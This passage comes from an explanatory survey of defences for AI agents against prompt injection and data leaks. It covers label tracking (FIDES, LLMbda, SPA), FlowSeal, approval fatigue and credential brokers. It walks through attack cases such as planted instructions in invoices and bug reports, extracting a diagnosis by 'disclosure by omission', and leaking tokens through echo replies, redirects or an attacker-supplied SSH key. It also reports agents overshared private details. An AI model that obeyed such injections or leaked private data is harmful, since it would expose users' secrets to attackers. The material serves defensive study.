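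The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the basic planner without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The security therefore came from the policy, and the benefit of hiding was a more useful agent.

The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. A company labelling its own data has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

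An agent can also act foolishly without violating the policy. One task was to change the user's password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so the planner looked only at the amounts, decided that a large one was suspicious, and changed the password. FIDES allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced it.

### Labels on conversations

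Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers any agent a programmer might write, including one that runs model-generated code. In LLMbda, a program can send text to a model and run the reply as code. Every value has a label, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything sent so far.

Two operations keep conversations apart. `fork` runs part of a program on a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy. `clear` empties the conversation. A programmer can combine them to build a quarantined model. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends the model Anna's email with a question about it, and keeps only the answer. The main conversation never contains the email, and the answer is labelled untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES have this separation built into their architecture, whereas an LLMbda programmer can add it wherever it is needed with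 a few lines of code.

A conversation can leak a secret in the same way as the variables in Fenton's program. This is a simplified version of an example from the paper, where `ask` sends a message to the model and returns the reply:

```
ask("Remember this: x = false")
if secret: ask("Now set x = true")
ask("What is x?")
```

If the secret is false, the program skips the second message, the conversation stays public, and anyone may read the answer, "false". If the secret is true, sending the second message would require raising the conversation's label from public to secret inside a branch that depends on the secret. The "no high upgrade" rule forbids this, so LLMbda halts.

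`clear` follows the same rule, because emptying a conversation also changes it. An observer can still learn the secret by noticing that the program halted, which the theorem does not rule out.

### The theorem

Consider an observer who may see data labelled m or lower. Two starting points e₀ and e₁, each consisting of a program and a conversation, are equivalent to this observer (written e₀ ~ₘ e₁) if they differ only in parts the observer may not see. For example, each might contain a different token labelled secret.

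Let μ₀(q) be the probability that a run from e₀ finishes with an outcome that looks like q to the observer, and define μ₁(q) in the same way for e₁. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or halt on a policy violation. The theorem is:

If e₀ ~ₘ e₁, there is an ω such that μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Letting some of the unfinished runs finish could make the two sets of outcomes identical. An observer who never learns about unfinished runs can't tell the two tokens apart. Garby and colleagues call this property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference and prove it for every program in the language.

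The limit on leakage follows in a few lines. Since ω(q) is at least as large as both μ₀(q) and μ₁(q), the larger of the two, added up over all outcomes, can't exceed 1. The larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2. If h₀ and h₁ are the chances that the two runs don't finish, μ₀ adds up to 1 − h₀ and μ₁ to 1 − h₁. Substituting these gives

½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (h₀ + h₁)/2

The left side measures how far apart the two sets of outcomes are, and the right side is the average chance of not finishing. If an agent fails to finish 2% of the time with either of two equally likely tokens, the difference is at most 0.02, and someone who guesses the token from one run will be right at most 51% of the time. If the agent fails to finish half the time with either token, the limit on the guesser's accuracy rises to 75%. The bound is most reassuring for agents that rarely break their own policies.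 It applies to a single run.

### Why the model can be anything

The theorem treats the model as an arbitrary function that takes the text of a conversation and gives a probability for each possible reply. The theorem holds no matter how the function works, even if an attacker trained the model.

This is possible because there are only two cases. If the observer may see the conversation, no secret has entered it, so its text is the same whichever token the program holds, and the same function applied to that text gives the same probabilities. If the conversation has a secret label, its text may differ between the two runs, and the replies may differ in any way. But every reply inherits the secret label, so the observer sees neither the reply nor anything computed from it. If the reply is code, LLMbda runs the code under that label too.

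To prove this, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as its label goes above m and puts an empty value in its place. A program run this way never uses the secret, so both starting points give the same probabilities. It also produces each outcome at least as often as in an ordinary run, since skipping a step can't make the program get stuck at that step. These probabilities are the ω in the theorem.

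The proof depends on the pessimistic assumption that a secret in a conversation may have affected every word of the reply. The same assumption causes label creep, so the theorem doesn't make labels more precise.

Garby and colleagues wrote both the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, so the theorems apply to the program that runs the agent. A separate theorem shows that this program produces outcomes with the probabilities given by the mathematical definition. The proofs do not cover the network request to the model's provider, where the researchers assume that each reply depends only on the conversation the program sends. If a provider gave its model a memory of earlier conversations, a secret could pass from one conversation to another without its label.

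### Assumptions and the override

Anyone who applies these results to a real agent has to accept several assumptions:

- The labels are correct. If a tool labels a private email as public, the theorem lets everyone read it.
- The tools are honest. A tool that secretly copies its inputs to another server leaks them after the check has passed. In the agent that Garby and colleagues tested, the tools were themselves LLMbda functions acting on a simulated bank, and the researchers list the missing model of real outside tools as a limitation.
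- The tools check labels before they act. LLMbda makes the check available, but a developer has to put it in every tool that can do harm.
- The observer has no clock. Neither guarantee covers a secret that changes how long the agent takes.
- The model's provider is trusted. A program may send a secret conversation to the model, and the theorem doesn't count that as a leak.

The last of these matters most for credentials, given the thefts Moore's team found at three providers. Someone could still steal a token from an agent that satisfies the theorem.

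Programs also need exceptions, so LLMbda has an override, `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. For example, a program might have a quarantined model sort an email into one of four categories, then endorse the category and use it as the subject line of a reply. The email's author can influence only which of the four categories appears, which is at most two bits of information. The override is a visible instruction in the program, so a reviewer can search for every use of it.

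`endorse` can't make a secret public. Garby and colleagues divide each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and `endorse` changes only the integrity part. They prove in their second theorem that the secrecy guarantee holds whatever the program endorses and whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies. A careless endorsement could therefore cause a payment to go to the wrong person, but it couldn't reveal a PIN to someone whose label doesn't allow them to see it.

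### Two failures in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, their agent written in LLMbda, with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In 873 of these runs, the split between planner and reader should have defeated the attack without labels, so the other 423 were a more serious test.

Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2 and came from the forged payment request in a file the user had told the agent to obey. The planner had endorsed the file's contents in advance, which this policy requires for such a task. The researchers ran each combination three times per model, so this attack worked in two of three attempts with GPT-5.2. That rate describes the risk to a user with such a task much better than two in 1,296 does.

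The failures are consistent with the theorems, because the program was deliberately written to give up integrity for that file. When the researchers removed the override, the attack failed, but the models also completed fewer legitimate tasks. Without an attack, Qwen3.7-plus completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36, and MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 instead of 31.

Designers of other systems face the same choice. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which checks an agent's code with the type system of the programming language Haskell before running it. TypeGuard resisted all 105 attack combinations in AgentDojo's Slack environment, but its policies reduced the number of completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8.

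### Secrets that outlast a request

FIDES and Randori handle one request at a time, but many assistants keep information from earlier requests. *SPA*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains a criminal's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. If the agent has stored the text without its labels, the untrusted invoice now looks like the agent's own memory.

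SPA, the system described in the paper, stores each result's value with its label and a short description. On Tuesday the planner sees only the description, which Monday's planner wrote before it had access to the invoice. The description shows that an invoice exists and what format it has, but not the account number or the instruction. If the new plan retrieves the invoice, the value comes back with its old label. A private document read on Monday therefore stays private on Tuesday, even if the user has forgotten where it came from.

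The planner writes a complete plan for each request in a language with only six kinds of step. Before the plan runs, a checker gives every step in a branch the label of the condition that branch depends on. It examines both branches, as Denning proposed, so it also catches leaks through a step that never runs.

Checking a plan in advance also means that a rejection reveals nothing about the secret values, because the verdict depends on the plan and the labels but not on those values. A tracker that halts a program midway can't guarantee this. SPA can still stop midway for other reasons, such as a tool returning data in the wrong format, and whether it stops can depend on a secret. The SPA paper also presents its rules without a theorem like the one for LLMbda.

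Despite this protection, a credential can still reach the planner if the user types it into a request. SPA's planner receives a record of earlier requests, which presumably includes their wording. A token that the user pasted into Monday's request would then be in the planner's context again on Tuesday.

To test persistence, the researchers split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests. With GPT-5.4 nano and no attack, the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. On the original single requests, the share fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the lost tasks needed to use outside data in an action that required trusted data.

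Planning before reading had already defeated nearly all of these attacks on its own, so the checks had few left to stop. With the checks, the attack success rate fell from 0.4% to 0.0% on the single requests and from 0.3% to 0.2% on the sequences. Two of the successes counted in the 0.2% came from runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan, so they look like scoring errors.

The attacks weren't designed for persistent agents either. Only 0.6% succeeded even against a version that had no label checks and showed stored values to later planners. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark is a weak test of attacks that wait in memory. The benchmark doesn't show how well the stored labels would protect against an attacker who had planned for them.

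### Microsoft's first deployments

Costa and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it as an experimental option in Agent Framework, a publicly available toolkit for building agents.

The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger files a report instructing it to read `.env`, a file where programmers often keep keys, and to post the contents as a public comment. If the model obeys, the framework lets it read the file, whose contents are labelled private. From then on, the whole context is private, and the comment tool accepts only public material, so the framework blocks the comment.

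The framework checks the label of everything the model has read rather than the wording of the comment, so writing the key backwards or hiding it in a poem wouldn't help the attacker, although either could defeat a filter that searches for the key. But the framework also blocks harmless comments. A developer can have it ask the user to approve a blocked call, but then the key's safety depends on how carefully the user checks the call.

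The default settings are a bigger problem. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted and public. If an unlabelled tool read `.env`, the framework would treat the key as public and let the comment go out. Microsoft is asking whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would help against injections, but the framework would still treat the key as public.

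Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version of label tracking for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The tracking works with GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds is not allowed to post publicly. This rule would have stopped the 2025 attack that Ganesan recounts, in which a public bug report led an agent to publish private code.

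Treating private repositories as trusted is only roughly right, because employees often copy strangers' text into them. Trust also affects what an agent may reveal. In Microsoft's sample policy for its chat program Teams, an agent whose context is entirely trusted may send a message to anyone, on the assumption that the user intended it. A similar policy for code wouldn't have stopped Together AI's agent from publishing a credential if the agent had read only the company's own files.

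Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for tools whose makers don't supply them. Someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from its inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy. Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's server and doesn't yet support other MCP servers, so a token can still leave through a tool the policies don't cover.

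## Who decides when protected information may be released?

An access token should go only to the service that issued it, so a program can apply the same rule every time. A diagnosis or a calendar is different, because its owner wants some people to know parts of it. A patient may want to share a diagnosis with the pharmacist but not with an employer. A colleague arranging a meeting needs to know that Thursday is taken, but not that the reason is a hospital appointment.

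According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. Researchers call this *contextual privacy*. For example, an assistant may need to give a courier a postal address but has no reason to include it in a product-support request.

Current models protect secrets that look like keys better than information whose sensitivity depends on context. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 office tasks that mixed necessary information with details the recipient shouldn't receive. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. In one task, an agent using GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background check when updating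 a hiring manager about a candidate.

These agents leaked something in 32.5% to 94.4% of the tasks, even though nobody was attacking them. The rates would be much lower in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something. They also worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and didn't tell the agents which details were protected. Even a model that knew the general norms would have to guess which disclosures a particular person would mind. Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, found that prompts based on such norms miss individual users' preferences.

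### When the attacker supplies the evidence

A model that judges each request has to rely on a conversation that the attacker partly writes. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. In one scenario, Jane's assistant holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. Emily can write to the assistant repeatedly, and she uses no prompt injection, only requests that look like normal work.

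An earlier project, SPR, developed instructions for such cases by having a language model alternately improve attacks and defences. The instructions tell the assistant to check who is asking for information, request consent from the person concerned, and wait for a reply from that person's own account. With these instructions, the assistant leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items when attackers forged consent or invented emergencies.

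But this procedure starts only if the assistant recognises a request for information. Shim and colleagues found three kinds of request that it often fails to recognise:

- **Shared work.** Emily creates a shared page and invites the assistant to contribute its section. The assistant treats this as collaboration and writes down the diagnosis.
- **Disclosure by omission.** Emily lists true and invented facts about Mark and asks for help removing the errors. The entries that the assistant leaves in place are the true ones.
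- **Separate channels.** Emily asks by email for a short confirmation without details, while a shared page asks for the details. The assistant doesn't connect the two.

These requests extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items. Another round of SPR's search for better instructions barely helped.

Disclosure by omission was the most effective method, and it works because a diagnosis is easy to guess. Emily can list twenty plausible conditions and learn from each deletion whether that condition is the diagnosis. She couldn't do this with a GitHub token, which has too many possible values to list.

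The assistant in these tests ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. Older models from OpenAI and Google leaked slightly more in the shared-work attack. Today's best models might do better, but results from Guo and colleagues suggest that they still often fail to notice when they disclose something private.

### A check outside the conversation

The defence that Shim and colleagues propose, FlowSeal, takes the decision to run a check away from the assistant. Someone first registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Software can fill in some of this from email sender fields, contact lists and document permissions. A program then intercepts every tool call that could send information out:

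```
if the recipient is on the trusted list: allow
if the recipient is on the blocked list: block
if the recipient may receive every registered record: allow
otherwise: ask the checker, and allow only if it answers "safe"
```

The checker is a separate language model call that receives only the protected records and the text the assistant is about to send. It doesn't see Emily's messages, so her story about a shared project can't persuade it. If it blocks the text, the assistant can rewrite it or ask Mark for permission.

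The table compares FlowSeal with two sets of SPR instructions. The first three rows give the share of protected items leaked, and the last gives the share of harmless tasks completed.

| Test | Simple consent instructions | Step-by-step procedure | FlowSeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared work | 31.8% | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Disclosure by omission | 54.7% | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
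| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 72.4% |

FlowSeal's leak rate ranged from 0% to 3.3% across the study's eight attacks. Of the five other defences, only the simple consent instructions completed more harmless tasks, but they leaked far more.

Despite the labels, the checker makes most of the decisions. FlowSeal treats every registered record as potentially exposed from the start, so nearly every message to someone who isn't on a list goes to the checker. The researchers tested two replacements for the checker, with every recipient unlisted and the owners ignoring requests for permission. With a rule that always blocked, the shared-work attack extracted 1.3% of items, but the assistant completed no harmless tasks. With a rule that always allowed, the assistant completed 79.4% of the tasks but leaked 24.9% of the items.

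FlowSeal also depends more on the assistant's cooperation than its designers suggest. Removing the instructions that explain the system to the assistant raised leakage in the shared-work attack from 0.5% to 8.8%, though the designers say those instructions aren't critical to security.

FIDES, the label-tracking agent described earlier, enforces its policies with ordinary code, not with its language model as Shim and colleagues claim. They did not test FIDES, but with correct labels it would probably have stopped all three attacks, because the assistant had read Mark's records. It would also have stopped a harmless reply to Emily, which FlowSeal's checker can let through.

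### What the proof leaves open

Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal never sends text derived from a protected record to an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly classifies the text as safe. The theorem follows almost directly from the design and gives no estimate of how often the checker is wrong. The measured leakage gives a rough indication, but only for attacks designed against other defences.

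The checker's main weakness is that it can miss a private fact that the assistant has reworded or put inside a longer sentence. The researchers also expect that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. FlowSeal can't protect a record that nobody registered, and in one test it released a health detail for this reason.

Blocking an edit may itself reveal information. If the checker blocks true statements about Mark but allows false ones, Emily can test her guesses by seeing which edits appear on the page. The checker's instructions require it to block denials as well as confirmations, which should help if it does so consistently.

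The researchers also tried FlowSeal on real Gmail and Notion accounts filled with invented data. They compared it with PrivacyChecker, in which a model advises the assistant on each disclosure but can't block it. Disclosure by omission extracted 34.7% of the items when the assistant used PrivacyChecker and none when it used FlowSeal. In one run, PrivacyChecker approved the disclosure because Emily's page described it in the language of US health privacy law. This test counted a leak only if a private fact appeared word for word, so it couldn't detect paraphrases.

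FlowSeal did much worse when it was supposed to release protected information. In another test, where the requests were legitimate and the owner agreed whenever the assistant asked, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records, while the other defences delivered 61.0% to 85.6%. The harmless tasks in the table don't show this problem because none of them needed protected information.

Shim and colleagues attribute the low figure to the assistant asking for consent less often, 0.71 times per run compared with about once for the other defences, but that explains only part of it. With SPR's step-by-step procedure, the assistant delivered about 66 records for every 100 requests it made. At that rate, it would have delivered about 47% of the records with 0.71 requests per run, so some probably failed to arrive even after the owner agreed. This is a serious limitation when the record is a diagnosis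 that the right people are supposed to receive.

### Asking only when the labels can't decide

A system can also leave doubtful cases to a person. But because of label creep, a simple tracker would request a decision on almost everything once the assistant has read something private. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to request one only when necessary.

Before each step, RTBAS uses a second model or a small trained classifier to pick out the parts of the conversation that the step needs. It combines their labels and hides from the assistant anything with a stricter label. RTBAS runs the resulting tool call if the policy permits it with the combined label, and otherwise asks the user. For example, it can recommend a product without asking, but it asks before sending a card number to an airline.

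As long as someone has labelled the data correctly, a wrong choice of passages can spoil the result but can't reveal what was hidden. The same is true of the similar method by Siddiqui and colleagues.

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping. The version with a second model asked the user for unnecessary approval in three tasks (8.1%), compared with eleven (29.7%) for a system that asked before every tool call. RTBAS completed 40% of the tasks if the user refused every request and 83% if the user approved them all, so more than half of the tasks it could complete required the user's approval.

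### What people approve

There is good evidence that people stop reading permission prompts, so asking less often should help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

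A model reviewing the same commands blocked 89% of them. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. The experiment also tested decisions about coding commands, which differ from decisions about whom to tell about a diagnosis.

Other studies support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software developers describe clicking through familiar prompts when tired or in a hurry. A system that learned from these approvals might mistake them for the developers' preferences.

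*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action itself may not include what a user needs to know, so even a careful reader may not have enough information. In the separate-channels attack, Jane might see only a request to edit a shared page, with no sign that Emily had asked for the details elsewhere.

People also make poor decisions when they aren't tired. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 people to write a message and compare it with an agent's draft, just once each. The researchers had chosen drafts that disclosed sensitive details, and they didn't mention privacy until after the choice. Of the participants, 48% preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good.

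The participants then rated how harmful the disclosures were. By these ratings, their own messages contained 15.7% of the harmful disclosures. If they had sent the agent's draft whenever they preferred it, the share would have been 38.4%, or 55.0% if they had also sent it when they liked both. Many cited the draft's tone or wording as the reason for their choice. The drafts came from models that are now old, but a model that writes better could make the same mistake more likely. An approval screen would probably work better if it named the private fact and the recipient than if it only showed a well-written email.

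Most approval systems ask the agent's user to approve a release, but the user may not be the person it would harm most. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a therapist's post reveals details of a patient's recovery. The therapist can approve the post, but that approval isn't the patient's consent. FlowSeal handles this better by asking the record's owner.

### Deciding in advance

A fixed rule leaves no case-by-case decision for a tired user to get wrong or an attacker to influence, and it suits keys well. Anthropic's automatic reviewer is supposed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand. The reviewer also checks whether a code repository is public before the agent uploads anything to it. A model still applies these rules, so they are less reliable than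 rules enforced by ordinary code.

People find it harder to make such rules for everyday information. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a short, simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request.

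Participants in another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including access to private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions, even though they had fewer prompts to read. Some of them joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that asking people fewer questions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. That is a problem for RTBAS too.

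Commercial agents offer few other options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the usual alternative to repeated prompts is to have actions reviewed by a model over which users may have little or no control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that no commercial product had adopted systems that ask only about risky actions, which are claimed to combine security with few prompts.

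### Releasing less

A designer can also limit what a wrong decision gives away. If a colleague's agent only needs a time for a meeting, the assistant can send one free slot instead of the whole calendar. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the application's developer lists possible answers, from a full explanation to a single time. The system chooses the least revealing answer that is enough for the task. It also attaches limits on who may receive the answer, how long they may keep it, and whether they may forward or store it.

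The limits attached to an answer matter after the first message. In one test, a system that only shortened the text failed to prevent 99.9% of the forbidden later uses, such as forwarding it or saving it in memory, while MNC failed to prevent 0.4%. MNC works only if it controls every agent and storage system that receives the answer, and it cannot stop a person who reads the message from repeating it.

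Harmless-looking disclosures can also reveal a secret when combined, even if they go to different recipients, as *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) points out. For example, an assistant that offers a free slot every week may eventually show that its user is away every second Thursday morning, which could suggest regular medical treatment.

One version of MNC therefore sets a budget for the total estimated risk, so its protection depends on how accurate the estimates are. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the share of completed tasks from 42.1% to 56.7%. It also increased the advantage that the best of five simulated attackers gained from the agents' internal messages, from 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Doubling the budget to 2.0 increased that advantage further but did not increase the share of completed tasks.

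*DP-MemView* (2026) sets a stricter limit for assistants with long-term memory. If a private attribute has a budget of B, everything an observer sees over many conversations can multiply or divide the odds about that attribute by at most e^B. Suppose an employer thinks an employee has a 10% chance of having a certain illness, or odds of 1 to 9. With a budget of 0.5, those odds can be multiplied by at most 1.65, so the employer's estimate can't rise above about 15%.

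The guarantee holds only if the model that writes the replies sees the limited view that the system has released and never the raw memory. The guarantee also applies to everyone who reads the replies. A budget that keeps the employer from learning about the illness also keeps the pharmacist from learning about it, so someone still has to decide to make an exception for the pharmacist.

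## Can an agent use a credential it never sees?

An access token is simpler to protect than a diagnosis, because the email assistant can file Anna's bug without reading the token. A credential broker can hold the token and add it to a request after the request has left the agent.

### Filing the bug

OpenAI offers a broker for agents that run in its sandboxes. For the email assistant, it would work like this:

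1. The user's application stores the GitHub token in a vault, which never gives the token back to anyone who asks. It also lists the only host that may receive the token, `api.github.com`.
2. When the task starts, the sandbox gets an environment variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. It contains a placeholder, a string that is useless anywhere else.
3. The model reads Anna's email and writes a command that sends a bug report to GitHub. The command puts the placeholder in the authorization header, the part of a web request where GitHub expects a token.
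4. The request goes through a network proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the destination against the list, replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub creates the report and replies with its number and address. The agent receives only this reply.

OpenAI keeps a separate list of the hosts that the sandbox may contact. A developer can therefore let the assistant visit a website without letting the proxy send the token there. Other brokers need only the name of a connection, such as "github-work", instead of a placeholder.

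This arrangement changes what a proof of secrecy has to cover. The assistant's context doesn't contain the token at the start. At each step the model produces a tool call a, the broker attaches the token s, and GitHub's reply G(s, a) goes into the context. The token can affect the context only through that reply. Suppose that for any two tokens s₁ and s₂ with the same permissions,

G(s₁, a) = G(s₂, a) for every call a that the broker forwards

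The context is then the same for both tokens after the first step, so the model chooses its next call with the same probabilities, and the argument repeats for every later step. (If GitHub's replies vary at random, their probabilities have to match.)

The model could follow every instruction in the false Anna's email and still reveal nothing about the token's characters. Noninterference for those characters now requires that the broker not put the token anywhere else and that GitHub not let the characters affect a reply or anything it publishes. GitHub presumably uses the token only to look up what the token permits, so the second condition should hold for most calls.

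The broker also keeps the token out of the prompts, so intruders like the ones Moore's team found would have copied only a placeholder. But if the model's provider also runs the vault, it still has the token in another of its systems. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024 it detected unauthorised access to secrets its customers had stored and advised them to replace their keys. A customer who runs the broker on their own computers avoids this risk but has to secure the broker themselves.

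### Sixteen probes of one vault

Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in its sandbox, each with a single connection, one to GitHub and the other to FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They decided in advance what each probe should find.

Five of the 16 probes tested whether the vault adds a credential only for the right host. Another ten covered environment variables, files, unrelated services, whether the code could observe the credential, and the internal addresses where cloud providers hand out credentials, with two probes for each. The last probe checked that a permitted call worked.

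All 16 gave the expected result. The researchers found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs often keep them. They also sent requests to three echo services, which reply with a copy of whatever they receive, and no credential came back. With the GitHub connection attached, a call to GitHub succeeded and a call to OpenAI failed because it had no key.

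The call to FRED failed too, though nothing leaked. FRED expects its key in the web address, but the connection was set up to send it in a header. Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether connections worked, and the 16 probes seem to include the successful call to GitHub but not the failed one to FRED.

That failure weakens the FRED experiment more than the total suggests. No call to FRED succeeded, so nothing confirms that the vault was adding the credential to any request. The credential's absence from the echo services' replies therefore proves little. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because the connection worked and two echo services still received no token.

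Kenney and colleagues list many things they didn't test, including redirects, the renewal of expiring tokens, browser tools, an approved service that becomes malicious, and DNS rebinding, in which an attacker makes a familiar host name point to a different computer. They also didn't check how the vault encrypts credentials or keeps customers apart, and they ran a fixed set of probes rather than an attack on a working agent. Their tests were far from a security audit, but they usefully show that the basic mechanism worked in one configuration.

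### Where the platforms add the token

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company once ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the agent's access tokens. A prompt injection could therefore expose the tokens just by getting Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who had them could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but this would have relied on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model can't do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the tokens out of the container where Claude's code runs.

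Several platforms now do this. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a placeholder system much like OpenAI's. Docker's *Manage credentials* covers sandboxes on a developer's own computer, and Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) covers sandboxes for which customers write the broker's rules as short programs.

| Platform | What the agent's code can read | What adds the real token | Where in the request |
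| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A placeholder | A network proxy outside the sandbox | Header |
| Anthropic | A placeholder | A substitution step as the request leaves the sandbox | Header, body or both |
| Docker | A fixed value such as "proxy-managed" | A proxy on the user's computer, outside the sandbox | Header |
| Cloudflare | Nothing | The customer's program, on the same machine as the sandbox | Header in the published example |

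For tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, OpenAI and Anthropic both handle authentication entirely outside the sandbox. Anthropic's proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and uses it to call the service.

A proxy has to decrypt a request before adding a token to it. Cloudflare does this by creating a certificate authority for each sandbox, which makes programs inside accept the proxy in place of the real website. The proxy can then read everything that passes through it, so it needs at least as much protection as the tokens it stores.

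The documentation also describes exceptions. Docker lets a developer turn on a "passthrough" setting that sends real OAuth tokens into the sandbox. In the customer-run sandboxes covered by OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, the agent's code can still read one key. That key can only connect a sandbox to OpenAI's service, so it is much less useful to an attacker than a general API key.

### How a credential can still get out

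The simplest remaining leak is an approved service that repeats the token in its reply. *Shell*, OpenAI's guide to its tool for running commands, includes an example where this could happen. The developer stores a test secret for httpbin.org, a public testing site, and the agent sends it to a page that returns the headers it received. The developer then asks the model what it sees. OpenAI states that raw secrets never appear in the model's context, but in this example that would be true only if something removed the secret from the reply. Kenney and colleagues' echo services don't show whether that would happen, because they were unapproved destinations and never received the token.

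Some brokers clean secrets out of the replies. *Credentials & Connections*, a guide to a broker from the security company Permit.io, explains that the broker searches each reply for the secret it has just added and for the encodings it produces itself. Permit.io calls this best-effort, and the search would probably miss a token that a service returned backwards.

Replacing placeholders in the body of a request is riskier than replacing them in the header, because the body contains the text of a bug report. Suppose the false Anna asks the assistant to include the value of `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a public report. The model has only the placeholder, so it writes that. If the broker replaces placeholders in the body too, it sends GitHub the real token, and GitHub publishes it unless its scanner catches it first. Anthropic's vaults replace placeholders in both places unless the developer chooses otherwise,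 though Anthropic notes that the body is more exposed and that most services need only the header.

A redirect can also send a token to an attacker. Many websites have pages that forward visitors to an address given in the link. If an approved service has such a page, an attacker can write a link that leads through it to his own server. A broker that follows the redirect itself and keeps the header would send the token to that server. The placeholder design avoids this if the program in the sandbox follows the redirect, because the proxy then checks the new destination as a separate request. OpenAI requires redirect destinations to have their own entries on the sandbox's list of permitted hosts.

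Loose host lists can cause the same leak without a redirect. In Permit.io's broker, an asterisk matches any text, including dots, so a token stored for `api.*` could go to `api.attacker.com`.

The agent may also obtain a new credential, because many services exchange a long-lived secret for a temporary session token. Anthropic warns that its broker works only on outgoing requests, so the new token arrives in the sandbox readable. Removing secrets from the replies wouldn't help if the broker searched only for the old one. Anthropic advises developers to perform the exchange themselves and store the new token in the vault.

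An attacker may not need to receive a secret. GitHub lets a token with enough permissions add a login key to an account. The false Anna could email the public half of her own key pair and ask the assistant to register it. If the assistant did, she would have access to the user's repositories, even though the token had stayed secret.

### What a misled agent can still do

A broker that checks only the host doesn't prevent the false Anna's confused deputy attack on the "payroll" repository. *How we contain Claude across products*, an account of security failures at Anthropic, describes two incidents that show where brokers do and don't help.

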